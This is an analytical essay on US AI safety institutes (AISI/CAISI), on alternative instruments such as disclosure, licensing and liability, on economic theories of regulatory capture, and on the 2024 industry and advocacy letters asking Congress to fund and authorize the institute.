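# Why AI firms support public AI safety institutions, and what critics say about regulatory capture

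## Public AI safety institutes and the other ways to regulate AI

A public AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops technical standards for them, usually without the power to punish companies or ban products. The United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Singapore and the United States each have one. The United States is also home to the leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

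Since 2024, several of those companies have asked Congress to fund the American institute and make it permanent by law. Many of them have also opposed laws that would make them pay for harm their models cause or require government permission before they release a model. Some critics think the industry has picked a weak overseer to avoid a strong one. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what the institute does and what the alternatives would do.

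### The American institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in late 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a measurement and standards agency, not a regulator, and its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance (House Science Committee, 2026). AISI's first tasks were to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to run tests.

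None of this was based on an act of Congress. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the Commerce Department could therefore change the institute's scope or abolish it by internal decision.

The institute's main work is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to allow this in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and NIST renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Under these agreements, developers give government evaluators access to unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Specialists from other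 agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

CAISI depends on voluntary cooperation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a news analysis from the summer of 2026, noted that nobody at the frontier companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) pointed out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by contrast, crashes cars into walls, publishes the results, and then prescribes national standards. CAISI can test AI systems, but it cannot set requirements for them.

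On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", though companies could already ignore the institute's standards without penalty. The name changed again in autumn 2026, after Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. By 12 October Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of the bills and commentary call it CAISI.

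NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's duties, beginning with serving as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The institute is also to help industry write voluntary standards, evaluate models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign models, including for hidden back doors. Its last listed duty is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The office that tests American companies' models is therefore also directed to resist some of the rules those companies face abroad, so a company could value it for reasons that have little to do with testing.

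When Congress authorizes an agency, it gives the agency a basis in law, so that no single administration can easily abolish it. Appropriating money is separate. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026 without ever having authorized it. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorize CAISI as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte thought this was too little and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew.

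The bill stalled after clearing committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. There has been no sign of a floor vote since, and in early December 2026 the institute still had no law specifically authorizing it.

### Four instruments

Testing is one of four policy tools that recur in American arguments about AI. Federal law had made little use of the other three as of 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reported that Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI.

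A testing and standards body examines models and writes down what good practice looks like. CAISI is the American example.

A disclosure law requires developers to publish or report certain facts about their models and safety procedures. Members of both parties introduced one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July 2026. It would require transparency reports and audits (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). California and New York have already passed their own laws on frontier models.

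Licensing means a company may not train or release a model without government permission. The current administration firmly rejected it, at least on paper, in Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to selected partners, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorizes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

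Transformer reported, however, that in 2026 the same administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it, with CAISI playing only a marginal role in the decisions. So the government can sometimes stop a model without a licensing law, but it has no standing procedure with criteria that companies can read in advance. A House bill of July 2026 would create a power to shut down or restrict risky models. Unlike a licensing law, this power would not require companies to get permission in advance. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, traced the bill to a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model.

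Liability is a developer's legal duty to pay for harm that its model causes or helps cause. Courts can already hear claims for such harm under ordinary injury law, but they may be hard to win. A House Democrat has circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The table sets out the pure form of each instrument. Real statutes often mix them.

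| Instrument | Who bears the cost | Who decides | What happens to a firm that does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and standards body | Taxpayers pay for the tests; the firm gives access and staff time | The firm, both on whether to take part and on whether to act on the results | Nothing by law; officials may tell the firm, or the public |
| Disclosure law | The firm pays for reports and any audits | Legislators choose what firms must reveal; the firm still chooses what to release | The public learns of the problem; a penalty follows only if the firm fails to report or misreports |
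| Licensing | The firm pays in preparation and delay; taxpayers or fees pay for the regulator | A government agency, before training or release | The firm may not proceed |
| Liability | The injured party at first; the firm or its insurer if a claim succeeds | A court, after the harm | The firm pays damages |

### One flawed model under each instrument

Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing a new model. Its own testers have missed that the model will write a working attack on the software that runs hospital drug pumps if a user presents the request as routine maintenance.

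If the company has a testing agreement, the institute's evaluators get the model before release and may find the flaw. They tell the company, which repairs it. Something close to this happened in 2025. In September, NIST announced in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that CAISI and its British counterpart had identified security problems in the two companies' systems. This is the institute's own account of its success, but it is supported by posts in which both companies described the improvements they made as a result. However, if a rival is about to launch and the repair would take a month, the company can legally release on schedule without making it. If the company has no testing agreement, the evaluators don't get the model before release at all.

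A disclosure law requires an AI company to publish a safety report, but even an honest report will omit a flaw that nobody at the company knows about. Requiring an outside audit as well makes it more likely that someone will find the flaw in time. Even then, the company may release the system as long as it reports what the law requires. Customers such as hospitals can read the report and refuse to buy, but attackers can read it too, which is one reason such laws usually need some exception for dangerous details.

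Under licensing, a company must satisfy an agency before it can release a model. If the agency's examiners find a flaw, the company must fix it before release and loses revenue each week it waits. If they miss the flaw, the model is released with a licence. A licensing agency therefore needs the same technical skill as a testing institute, and the two could report identical findings, but only the agency can block the release.

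Liability requires no examination of the model. If an attacker uses a released model and patients are harmed, the hospital sues the company. The rule can still protect patients beforehand, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for flaws. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 2 percent, the damage would be $1 billion, and a court would hold the company responsible in one case out of four. The company's expected bill is then 0.02 × 0.25 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so it is worth spending $3 million on a search that would find and remove the flaw. If plaintiffs win only one case in ten, the expected bill drops to $2 million and the search costs more than it saves. The rules of proof in a liability bill can therefore matter as much as the sums at stake, which is why companies care about them. The calculation also fails if the damage is larger than the company could pay.

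The different ways of regulating AI interact. A regulator might require an institute's test report for a licence, or a hospital suing an AI company might use the report as evidence that the company knew about a flaw. A company that welcomes voluntary testing accepts a small burden now and some risk that a later Congress will attach consequences to the results.

### Capture and the puzzle

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to a policy outcome that is against the public interest. An industry's support for a policy is therefore not enough to establish capture. A critic must also show that the policy harms the public and that the industry's influence brought it about.

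The AI industry clearly supports the institute. Leading developers were already asking Congress to authorize it in 2024, alongside the Center for AI Policy, which favored it on safety grounds. In February 2026 the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed a Senate bill to strengthen NIST and CAISI, in a statement collected by Senator Young's office in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). By August OpenAI was urging policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing. The industry, often including the same companies, has been much less receptive to licensing and liability.

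The pattern in the table may arise because firms back the instrument that burdens them least and leaves the decisions with them. The pattern alone doesn't prove this, because a company that sincerely believed nobody yet knows how to write good binding rules for AI would also ask for a testing institute first and object to licences. Economists have also described more than one route to capture, and in some of them the firms want strict rules.

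Whether a voluntary institute benefits the public also depends on what it is compared with. An institute that finds some flaws is better than no oversight at all, whatever its supporters' motives, but it could be worse than a licensing agency or a strong liability law that Congress would otherwise have passed. Critics who call the institute a product of capture are usually comparing it with these stronger alternatives, so they need some evidence that Congress could realistically have passed one. That is hard to show for Washington in 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes consensus as elusive and Trump as opposed to regulation. It may be easier to show that states could pass stronger laws.

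### Main dates

- Late 2023: the Biden administration creates AISI inside NIST.
- 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to pre-deployment testing, and developers ask Congress to authorize the institute.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick renames AISI as CAISI.
- 5 May 2026: NIST announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models and disclaims mandatory licensing.
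- 25 June 2026: the House Science Committee approves a bill to authorize the institute.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the "super intelligence" order; CAISI has become CAISSI by 12 October.
- Early December 2026: the institute still has no authorizing law.

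## What economic theory says about why firms support oversight

AI developers have mostly asked for a testing institute without powers and resisted licences. The best-known economic account of why companies welcome regulation predicts instead that large firms will ask for strict rules that smaller rivals can't meet. Other accounts fit the developers' behavior better, though some involve no capture.

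### Rules that keep rivals out

The classic account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He started from the government's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can ask the government to use that power in four ways: to give it money, to keep out new competitors, to hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and to fix prices.

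Government money has a drawback for an industry, because newcomers will claim a share of it. Stigler's example was the American oil industry, which obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year. Cash payments of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share them with every new refinery. Control over entry avoids this problem. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

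Voters tolerate such arrangements because each of them loses only a little and has no reason to study the policy. Each firm stands to gain a lot, so it will pay for campaigns and lobbying, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler thought there were limits to what industries could get from regulation. Small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market. The smallest refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Official procedures also cause delays, and powerful outsiders get a say in decisions. A large AI developer might decide against helping to create a licensing agency partly because it could not be sure of controlling the agency afterwards.

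CAISI fits Stigler's category of complementary products better than his category of entry control, because it can't keep anyone out of the market. Airlines supported federal subsidies for airports because airports make flights easier to sell, and government tests could make AI models easier to sell.

The economist Sam Peltzman later softened Stigler's thesis. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition. For example, drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and many smaller banks left the market.

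### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that it also has to obey. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how this can happen in an industry with one dominant firm and several small competitors, for example when the dominant firm persuades the government to impose a product standard.

1. The standard raises everyone's costs, but it raises the small firms' costs more.
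2. The small firms supply less at any given price.
3. Customers who can't buy from them turn to the dominant firm, which can now sell its original output at a higher price.
4. The dominant firm profits if this price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost.

If the standard adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit but lets it charge $3 more, the firm gains $2 on every unit it sells. The price increase will be larger if customers are reluctant to go without the product. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the dominant firm to lose money first, and it can work even if no rival leaves the market.

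Many of the costs of complying with an AI law would be fixed, because a company needs roughly the same tests, reports and lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 25 percent for a start-up that takes in $20 million. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has alleged regulatory capture based on this kind of difference.

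Unlike the costs in the four steps above, a fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a start-up that stays in business has no reason to supply less. The large company gains only if the cost drives rivals out or stops new ones from entering. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* therefore examines the range of fixed costs over which the strategy is profitable. The cost must be high enough to make rivals leave, but not so high that the firm that asked for it spends more than it gains.

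An exemption for small developers would remove most of this advantage, so a company that wanted the barrier would oppose the exemption. A voluntary institute imposes no costs on a start-up that doesn't take part. It could still become a barrier if large customers, such as hospitals or government departments, required a government test and the institute had time to test only the biggest companies' models.

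### Moral and commercial backers of one rule

Bruce Yandle spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed regulations as a government economist. He expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but found that some feared he would succeed. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. A politician could please both groups while talking only about morals.

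In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the commercial backers of a rule care about its details. Bootleggers want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but would not support a ban on drinking it. The American Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups and also the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, whose western competitors lost the advantage of a cleaner product. Yandle's other clues to commercial backing include exemptions for existing plants and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

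The R Street Institute, an American think tank, has applied the bootleggers and Baptists model to AI, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The requests for an institute had both kinds of backer, since companies and campaign groups made them together. But the theory also requires the bootleggers to profit, and it isn't obvious how the companies would, since the institute can't stop anyone from doing business. A critic would have to find a provision that hurts a competitor or shields the companies from something worse. Even a rule that bootleggers support can still be a good one, because the Baptists' reasons for it may be right.

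Yandle's later article also discusses liability under common law, the judge-made law that governs most injury claims. Judges are somewhat unpredictable and have shut polluters down. An industry with a national market can't organize a cartel around such decisions, but it can operate comfortably under a uniform federal standard that is tougher on newcomers. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would prefer one federal standards body to injury suits in fifty states.

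Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also worries about capture but reaches a conclusion AI companies might partly welcome. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, who help shape them, and that courts should mostly apply the existing general law of injury, contract and fraud to AI. On this view, a company can have respectable reasons to oppose a new AI liability statute. Asking for immunity from ordinary injury law is harder to defend, because Dickinson relies on that law to deal with harm.

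### Mild oversight in place of strict law

In Stigler's theory, firms want more regulation than the public needs, but a firm may also want less. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on preventing regulatory capture, used the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens or prevents rules. A firm could do this by supporting a weak institute, if legislators then concluded that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

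Yew and Judge (2025) made a related argument about the companies' own safety work in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They examined privacy technology, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques (methods for making models behave as intended) as ways to influence the law, in addition to any effect these tools have on safety.

The decision to back an institute for this reason comes down to a short calculation. The firm should do it if

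B − C + (p0 − p1)L > 0

Here B is the firm's direct gain from the institute, such as useful test results, and C is the burden the institute places on the firm, such as staff time and the risk of embarrassing findings. L is the firm's loss if a strict law passes. The chance of that law is p0 without the institute and p1 with it.

In this example, the firm's direct benefit from the institute (B) is $2 million, its direct cost (C) is $5 million, and its loss under a strict law (L) would be $200 million. The chance of a strict law without the institute (p0) is 0.30. On direct costs and benefits alone, the firm would lose $3 million. If it expects the institute to reduce the chance of a strict law to 0.25, the total in millions of dollars is 2 − 5 + 0.05 × 200 = +7, and the firm should support the institute. If it expects the chance to rise to 0.35, the total is 2 − 5 − 0.05 × 200 = −13, and the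 firm should oppose the institute.

The chance could move either way. It might fall if Congress decides that testing is enough. It might rise if the institute finds something alarming, or because its staff would have the skills that a licensing agency would need. With these numbers, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points would cover the firm's loss, so two sensible executives could disagree about what to do. An outsider who sees the firm sign a letter can't tell which forecast it made, or whether it made one. If B were 8 instead of 2, the firm would gain $3 million even if the institute had no effect on the law.

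An institute can't reduce the chance of a strict law below zero, so the most the firm can gain from a lower chance is p0 × L. If p0 is only 0.01, that is $2 million, which doesn't cover the $3 million loss. Firms with this motive should therefore lose interest in the institute when the threat of a strict law goes away, and outsiders can check whether they do.

The threat of strict federal laws looked fairly small by the summer of 2026, after Trump's June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but OpenAI still urged policymakers to strengthen CAISI in August. I take this as only weak evidence against the simplest version of the motive. States can also pass strict laws, and a company might support a federal institute in the hope of getting preemption in return, meaning a federal law that blocks or overrides state laws.

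Even if a firm does reason this way, it isn't necessarily causing capture, because the calculation leaves out how the strict law would affect the public.

### Control through information

Companies can also influence an agency by overloading its officials with information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described this in American rulemaking, using pollution and toxic chemicals as the main case. The law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives and puts almost no limit on their length or number. Companies with money and expertise send letters, technical memoranda, petitions and notices of appeal. Public interest groups can't afford to read it all and gradually drop out, leaving overworked officials to deal mainly with the industry. A participant can therefore win by wearing the others down, without persuading anyone.

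This can happen even if officials are determined to resist and companies aren't trying to manipulate them. The other kinds of capture described so far, by contrast, depend on firms wanting a particular result.

Information capture also has a broader meaning, which covers any influence firms gain because the officials who oversee them depend on them for facts and expertise. This meaning is more relevant to an AI institute. CAISI doesn't write binding rules, so nobody can overwhelm it with formal comments on them. But it needs developers to provide unreleased models and explain how they work. A developer that dislikes its questions can withdraw, so its evaluators may come to test what is convenient for the companies.

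On the other hand, a government without an institute would depend on the companies even more, because legislators would have to take the companies' word for what their models can do. Whether the institute reduces or worsens information capture depends on whether it can build its own expertise and how freely it can publish its findings.

### Reasons that need no capture

Some of the reasons to support an institute are selfish but harmless, because the public gains as well.

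Good safety tests are expensive to develop, and everyone can use them once they exist. Suppose a reliable test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon costs $10 million to develop and is worth $3 million to each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, although it is worth $15 million to all five together. They could share the bill, but each would prefer to let the others pay. A publicly funded institute solves this problem, so the companies would naturally ask for one.

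Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI developers who share safety information directly with each other risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a third party in the middle. The third party could be the government or a private body. Ball proposes that private bodies, supervised by the government, certify developers who volunteer. In return, the developers would get a safe harbour from injury suits over their customers' misuse of the models. A company could support this plan because it wants better safety practices, fewer lawsuits, or both.

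The government also has expertise that companies can't buy. If a model answers a question about nuclear weapons, the people who can judge how close the answer comes to secret information are mostly those with access to it. A company without that access might not know that its model is dangerous.

Oversight can also help firms earn customers' trust. A hospital can't easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and every developer will say its own model is safe. An outside test is more convincing because the model could have failed it. A company that believes its model is better than its rivals' has a reason to want demanding tests and published results, while one that only wants an official seal would prefer easy tests and confidential results.

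Finally, a developer may want a rule that binds every firm, including itself. Suppose two rivals would both like to spend an extra month testing. If only one does, it loses customers to the other, but a law requiring both to do it would remove that disadvantage. Such a company could sincerely ask for the law while refusing to do the extra testing without it. A voluntary institute wouldn't solve the problem, because the rival could still skip the extra month.

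### When firms gain from strict rules, and when weak rules backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show how a binding rule can benefit the companies it regulates. The two companies in the model are a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

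The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither. The companies then agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it. Either of them can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the final product, and the cost of each company's contribution rises with its square. The payoffs are

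developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where β₀ is the level of safety when the developer has finished, β₁ is the final level, r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the companies' costs.

The table shows what happens under three policies, assuming that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, as in the paper's examples, and that the companies split the revenue equally.

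| Policy | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule in the second row makes the product less safe than no rule at all. Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.4, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to supply the full amount. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a small profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule of this kind reduces safety.

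In the third row, strict rules for both companies double the level of safety and raise both payoffs. The companies couldn't achieve this by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would do better to add 0.25 than the promised 0.5. The specialist would then earn 0.3125 and the developer 0.125, which is less than the developer gets with no rule. The developer can foresee this, so it won't invest 0.5. A law makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some real companies call for regulation.

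I think the model is more useful for judging what companies ask for in addition to an institute than the institute itself, since voluntary testing sets no minimum that anyone must meet. A developer that wants the law to regulate only the uses of AI is asking for something like the second row. The model has no rival developers, so it supports the idea of a binding promise between a developer and its business partners but doesn't directly show that a rule would stop a race between developers. It also assumes that safer products earn more money and leaves out harm to bystanders, which is the main reason many people want AI regulation.

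### Why AI may be prone to capture, and what would prove it

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has unusually great potential for capture. The technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large companies hold much of the power. Each of these features fits one of the models above. Complexity makes officials depend on the companies for information. High stakes give Yandle's bootleggers the moral case they need. A few large companies can organize more easily than many small ones, and each can expect a bigger share of the gains.

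Metcalf is mostly concerned that powerful organizations will use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, at the expense of smaller developers and the public. Metcalf is therefore warning about strict laws at least as much as about a weak institute. The argument is that the industry is prone to capture, not that capture has already happened.

To show that an industry has captured its regulator, a critic needs evidence that rules out a public-interest explanation, which Stigler himself failed to provide. He found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where the average railroad journey was longer. Trucks competed less with railroads over long distances, so he saw the pattern as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report Carpenter's objection that states with long railroad journeys may have been less densely populated. Heavy trucks would have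 endangered fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as public harm caused by industry influence, a definition that draws partly on Carpenter's work. The AI institute raises the same difficulty as the truck example. Companies like an institute with no power to punish them, but a cautious legislator who didn't yet know what to require of AI developers might create one too. The evidence of capture would be stronger if a committee had removed mandatory tests from a bill after companies lobbied against them, and there were good independent reasons to think the tests would have worked.

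### What each motive predicts

The table gives the behavior that each motive would produce if it were the only one. Real companies probably have several.

| Motive | Letters to Congress | Bill texts the firm favors | Position on liability | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rivals out | Large firms ask for strict rules; small firms object | Costly duties with no exemption for small developers; easier terms for existing products | Prefers uniform federal rules to lawsuits | Large firms spend money to pass strict bills |
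| Head off strict law | Firms praise the institute and warn against hasty regulation | Voluntary tests, no penalties, preemption of state laws | Opposes new liability; seeks a safe harbour | More money against strict bills than for the institute; interest fades with the threat |
| Influence through information | Firms ask for a close working relationship with the institute | Firms choose what to submit; results stay confidential | No clear prediction | Money for technical staff who work with officials and attend standards meetings |
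| Shared tests, trust and classified expertise | Firms ask for money and skilled staff; universities and small firms may join | Published methods, secure facilities, tests open to all developers | No clear prediction | Firms provide models and staff time even when no strict law is likely |
| Escape a race | Firms ask for binding rules on themselves and their rivals | Mandatory tests with penalties for every frontier developer | Can accept liability if it applies to all | Firms support strict bills that would cost them money |

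A letter that asks Congress to fund the institute fits at least three of the rows: heading off strict laws, influence through information, and the shared benefits of testing. A company that wants to keep rivals out or escape a race might also sign it, as a first step towards mandatory tests. Looking at who else signed doesn't help much, because campaign groups would support a good proposal as readily as they would side with Yandle's bootleggers.

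Opposition to liability is only a little more informative. A company that wants to prevent strict laws will oppose liability, but so will one that values the institute's tests and doesn't want to pay damages. Support for strict rules is also ambiguous, since it could come from a company that wants to escape a race with other frontier developers or from one that wants to drive out smaller rivals. A company's position on small developers helps distinguish these motives, because a company worried about a race can accept an exemption for a start-up with $20 million in revenue, while one that wants to keep start-ups out can't.

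The most useful evidence of a company's motives comes from choices that require it to give something up. If it keeps giving the institute its models to test when no strict law is likely, it probably values the tests. If it supports the institute only in bills that also override state laws, it probably cares more about overriding those laws.

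## The letters to Congress: who signed and what they wanted

Letters are the clearest public record of what AI companies asked Congress for and who joined them, though a company gives up almost nothing by signing one. Companies, universities and campaign groups sent three joint letters in 2024, none of which mentioned liability, licensing or penalties. In September 2026, some of the same campaign groups asked the Senate for binding rules in a letter that no company signed.

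### Three letters in 2024

The letter of 23 April 2024 asked Congress to give NIST the extra $47.7 million the agency had requested for AI research, standards and testing. Five organizations led it: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on emerging technology; the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; the Federation of American Scientists; Public Knowledge, a consumer group; and BSA, the software industry's trade association. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) counted more than 80 signatories, while ARI's director, Gastfriend (2024), counted more than 90 in *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request*. The Senate version has 88 names, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also the American Civil Liberties Union and the consumer group Public Citizen.

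In the letter, which the Federation of American Scientists published, the signatories complained that Congress had just cut NIST's budget by more than 10 percent and that many of its buildings were in disrepair. They also called standards and test methods "prerequisites for any effective AI governance framework". An organization could make that argument whether it wants strict laws later or hopes the standards will be enough. The signatories wrote that the money would help NIST "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", although NIST doesn't regulate AI.

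On 29 July 2024, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for technology companies, wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House committees that handle NIST to ask for a law. The Senate committee planned to consider a bill to authorize AISI that week. Gastfriend (2024) reports more than 45 signatories in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*.

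This letter makes the fullest case from a business point of view. The signatories argued that many companies were putting off using AI partly because they worried about the risks, and that voluntary standards would reassure them. They cited a survey in which half of small businesses named regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle. They said a law would guarantee companies of all sizes a continuing voice in the standards, and that companies would be less likely to find the standards too burdensome if industry helped write them. In their view, American innovators were best placed to explain which guidelines were needed. The signatories also mentioned, apparently as a point in NIST's favor, that it has no regulatory authority.

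Critics who suspect the companies of choosing a weak overseer could cite this letter as strong support. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, also signed it. An organization can sign a letter because it wants Congress to grant the request, even if it doesn't accept every argument in the letter.

The letter of 21 October 2024 was shorter and had better-known signatories. ITI and ARI again led it, and Anthropic and Google signed for the first time. SIIA (2024), the software trade group that later welcomed the Senate's CAISI bill, also signed the letter and published the text. The letter asked the leaders of both chambers to authorize the institute before that Congress ended. It described the institute's work as research, development and pre-deployment testing, a term that appears in neither of the earlier letters. The signatories mainly argued that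 other countries were setting up institutes and might write the rules if the United States didn't secure its own.

The two lead organizations, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), gave slightly different reasons for supporting the legislation in ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. ARI's president, Brad Carson, wanted the government to lead on "voluntary standards and testing" and called the legislation the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, emphasized certainty, innovation and the adoption of AI. That Congress ended without passing the legislation.

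None of the three letters took a position on liability, licensing, penalties or preemption. They also left open whether developers would have to submit their models for testing, whether the institute would publish its results, and what would happen to a model that did badly. The signatories would probably have disagreed about most of this, so we can't tell from the omissions whether the companies backed the institute to avoid stricter rules or the organizers included only what everyone could sign.

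### The October signatories

The October letter has 66 signatories. The table sorts them by what they mainly do, which involves some judgment. Cohere, for example, trains its own models but isn't usually counted among the frontier developers, and Palantir is both a software company and a defense contractor.

| Group | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
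| Other software and service firms | 15 | Accenture, Autodesk, Canva, Clarifai, Cohere, GitHub, Hugging Face, IBM, Indeed, Intuit, Leela AI, Nielsen, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce, Trustible |
| Chip and hardware makers | 12 | AMD, Cisco, GlobalFoundries, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Juniper Networks, Keysight, Lenovo, Micron, Motorola Solutions, Samsung Electronics America, Schneider Electric |
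| Defense contractors | 3 | General Dynamics Information Technology, Lockheed Martin, Palantir |
| Universities | 4 | Capitol Technology University, Carnegie Mellon, Drexel, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Investors | 2 | A.Capital, SV Angel |
| Trade groups | 7 | BSA, Consumer Technology Association, Internet Works, ITI, National Retail Federation, SIIA, TechNet |
| Campaign groups, think tanks and research nonprofits | 17 | AI Policy Institute, ARI, Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CivAI, Common Crawl Foundation, EleutherAI, Encode Justice, FAIR Institute, FAR AI, Federation of American Scientists, Inclusive Abundance Action, Institute for Progress, ITIF Center for Data Innovation, Public Knowledge, SeedAI, Thorn |

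Businesses, investors and trade groups supplied 45 of the 66 names. Not all 45 were independent of one another, since Microsoft owns GitHub and the trade groups represent companies, some of which also signed.

Few signatories individually explained why they signed. The closest substitute is the statements they wrote when they joined the institute's consortium, a group of more than 200 organizations that NIST set up in February 2024 to help with guidelines and measurement. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* collects these statements, most of which read like press releases. In them, organizations explain why they wanted to work with the institute, which is slightly different from why they wanted Congress to authorize it.

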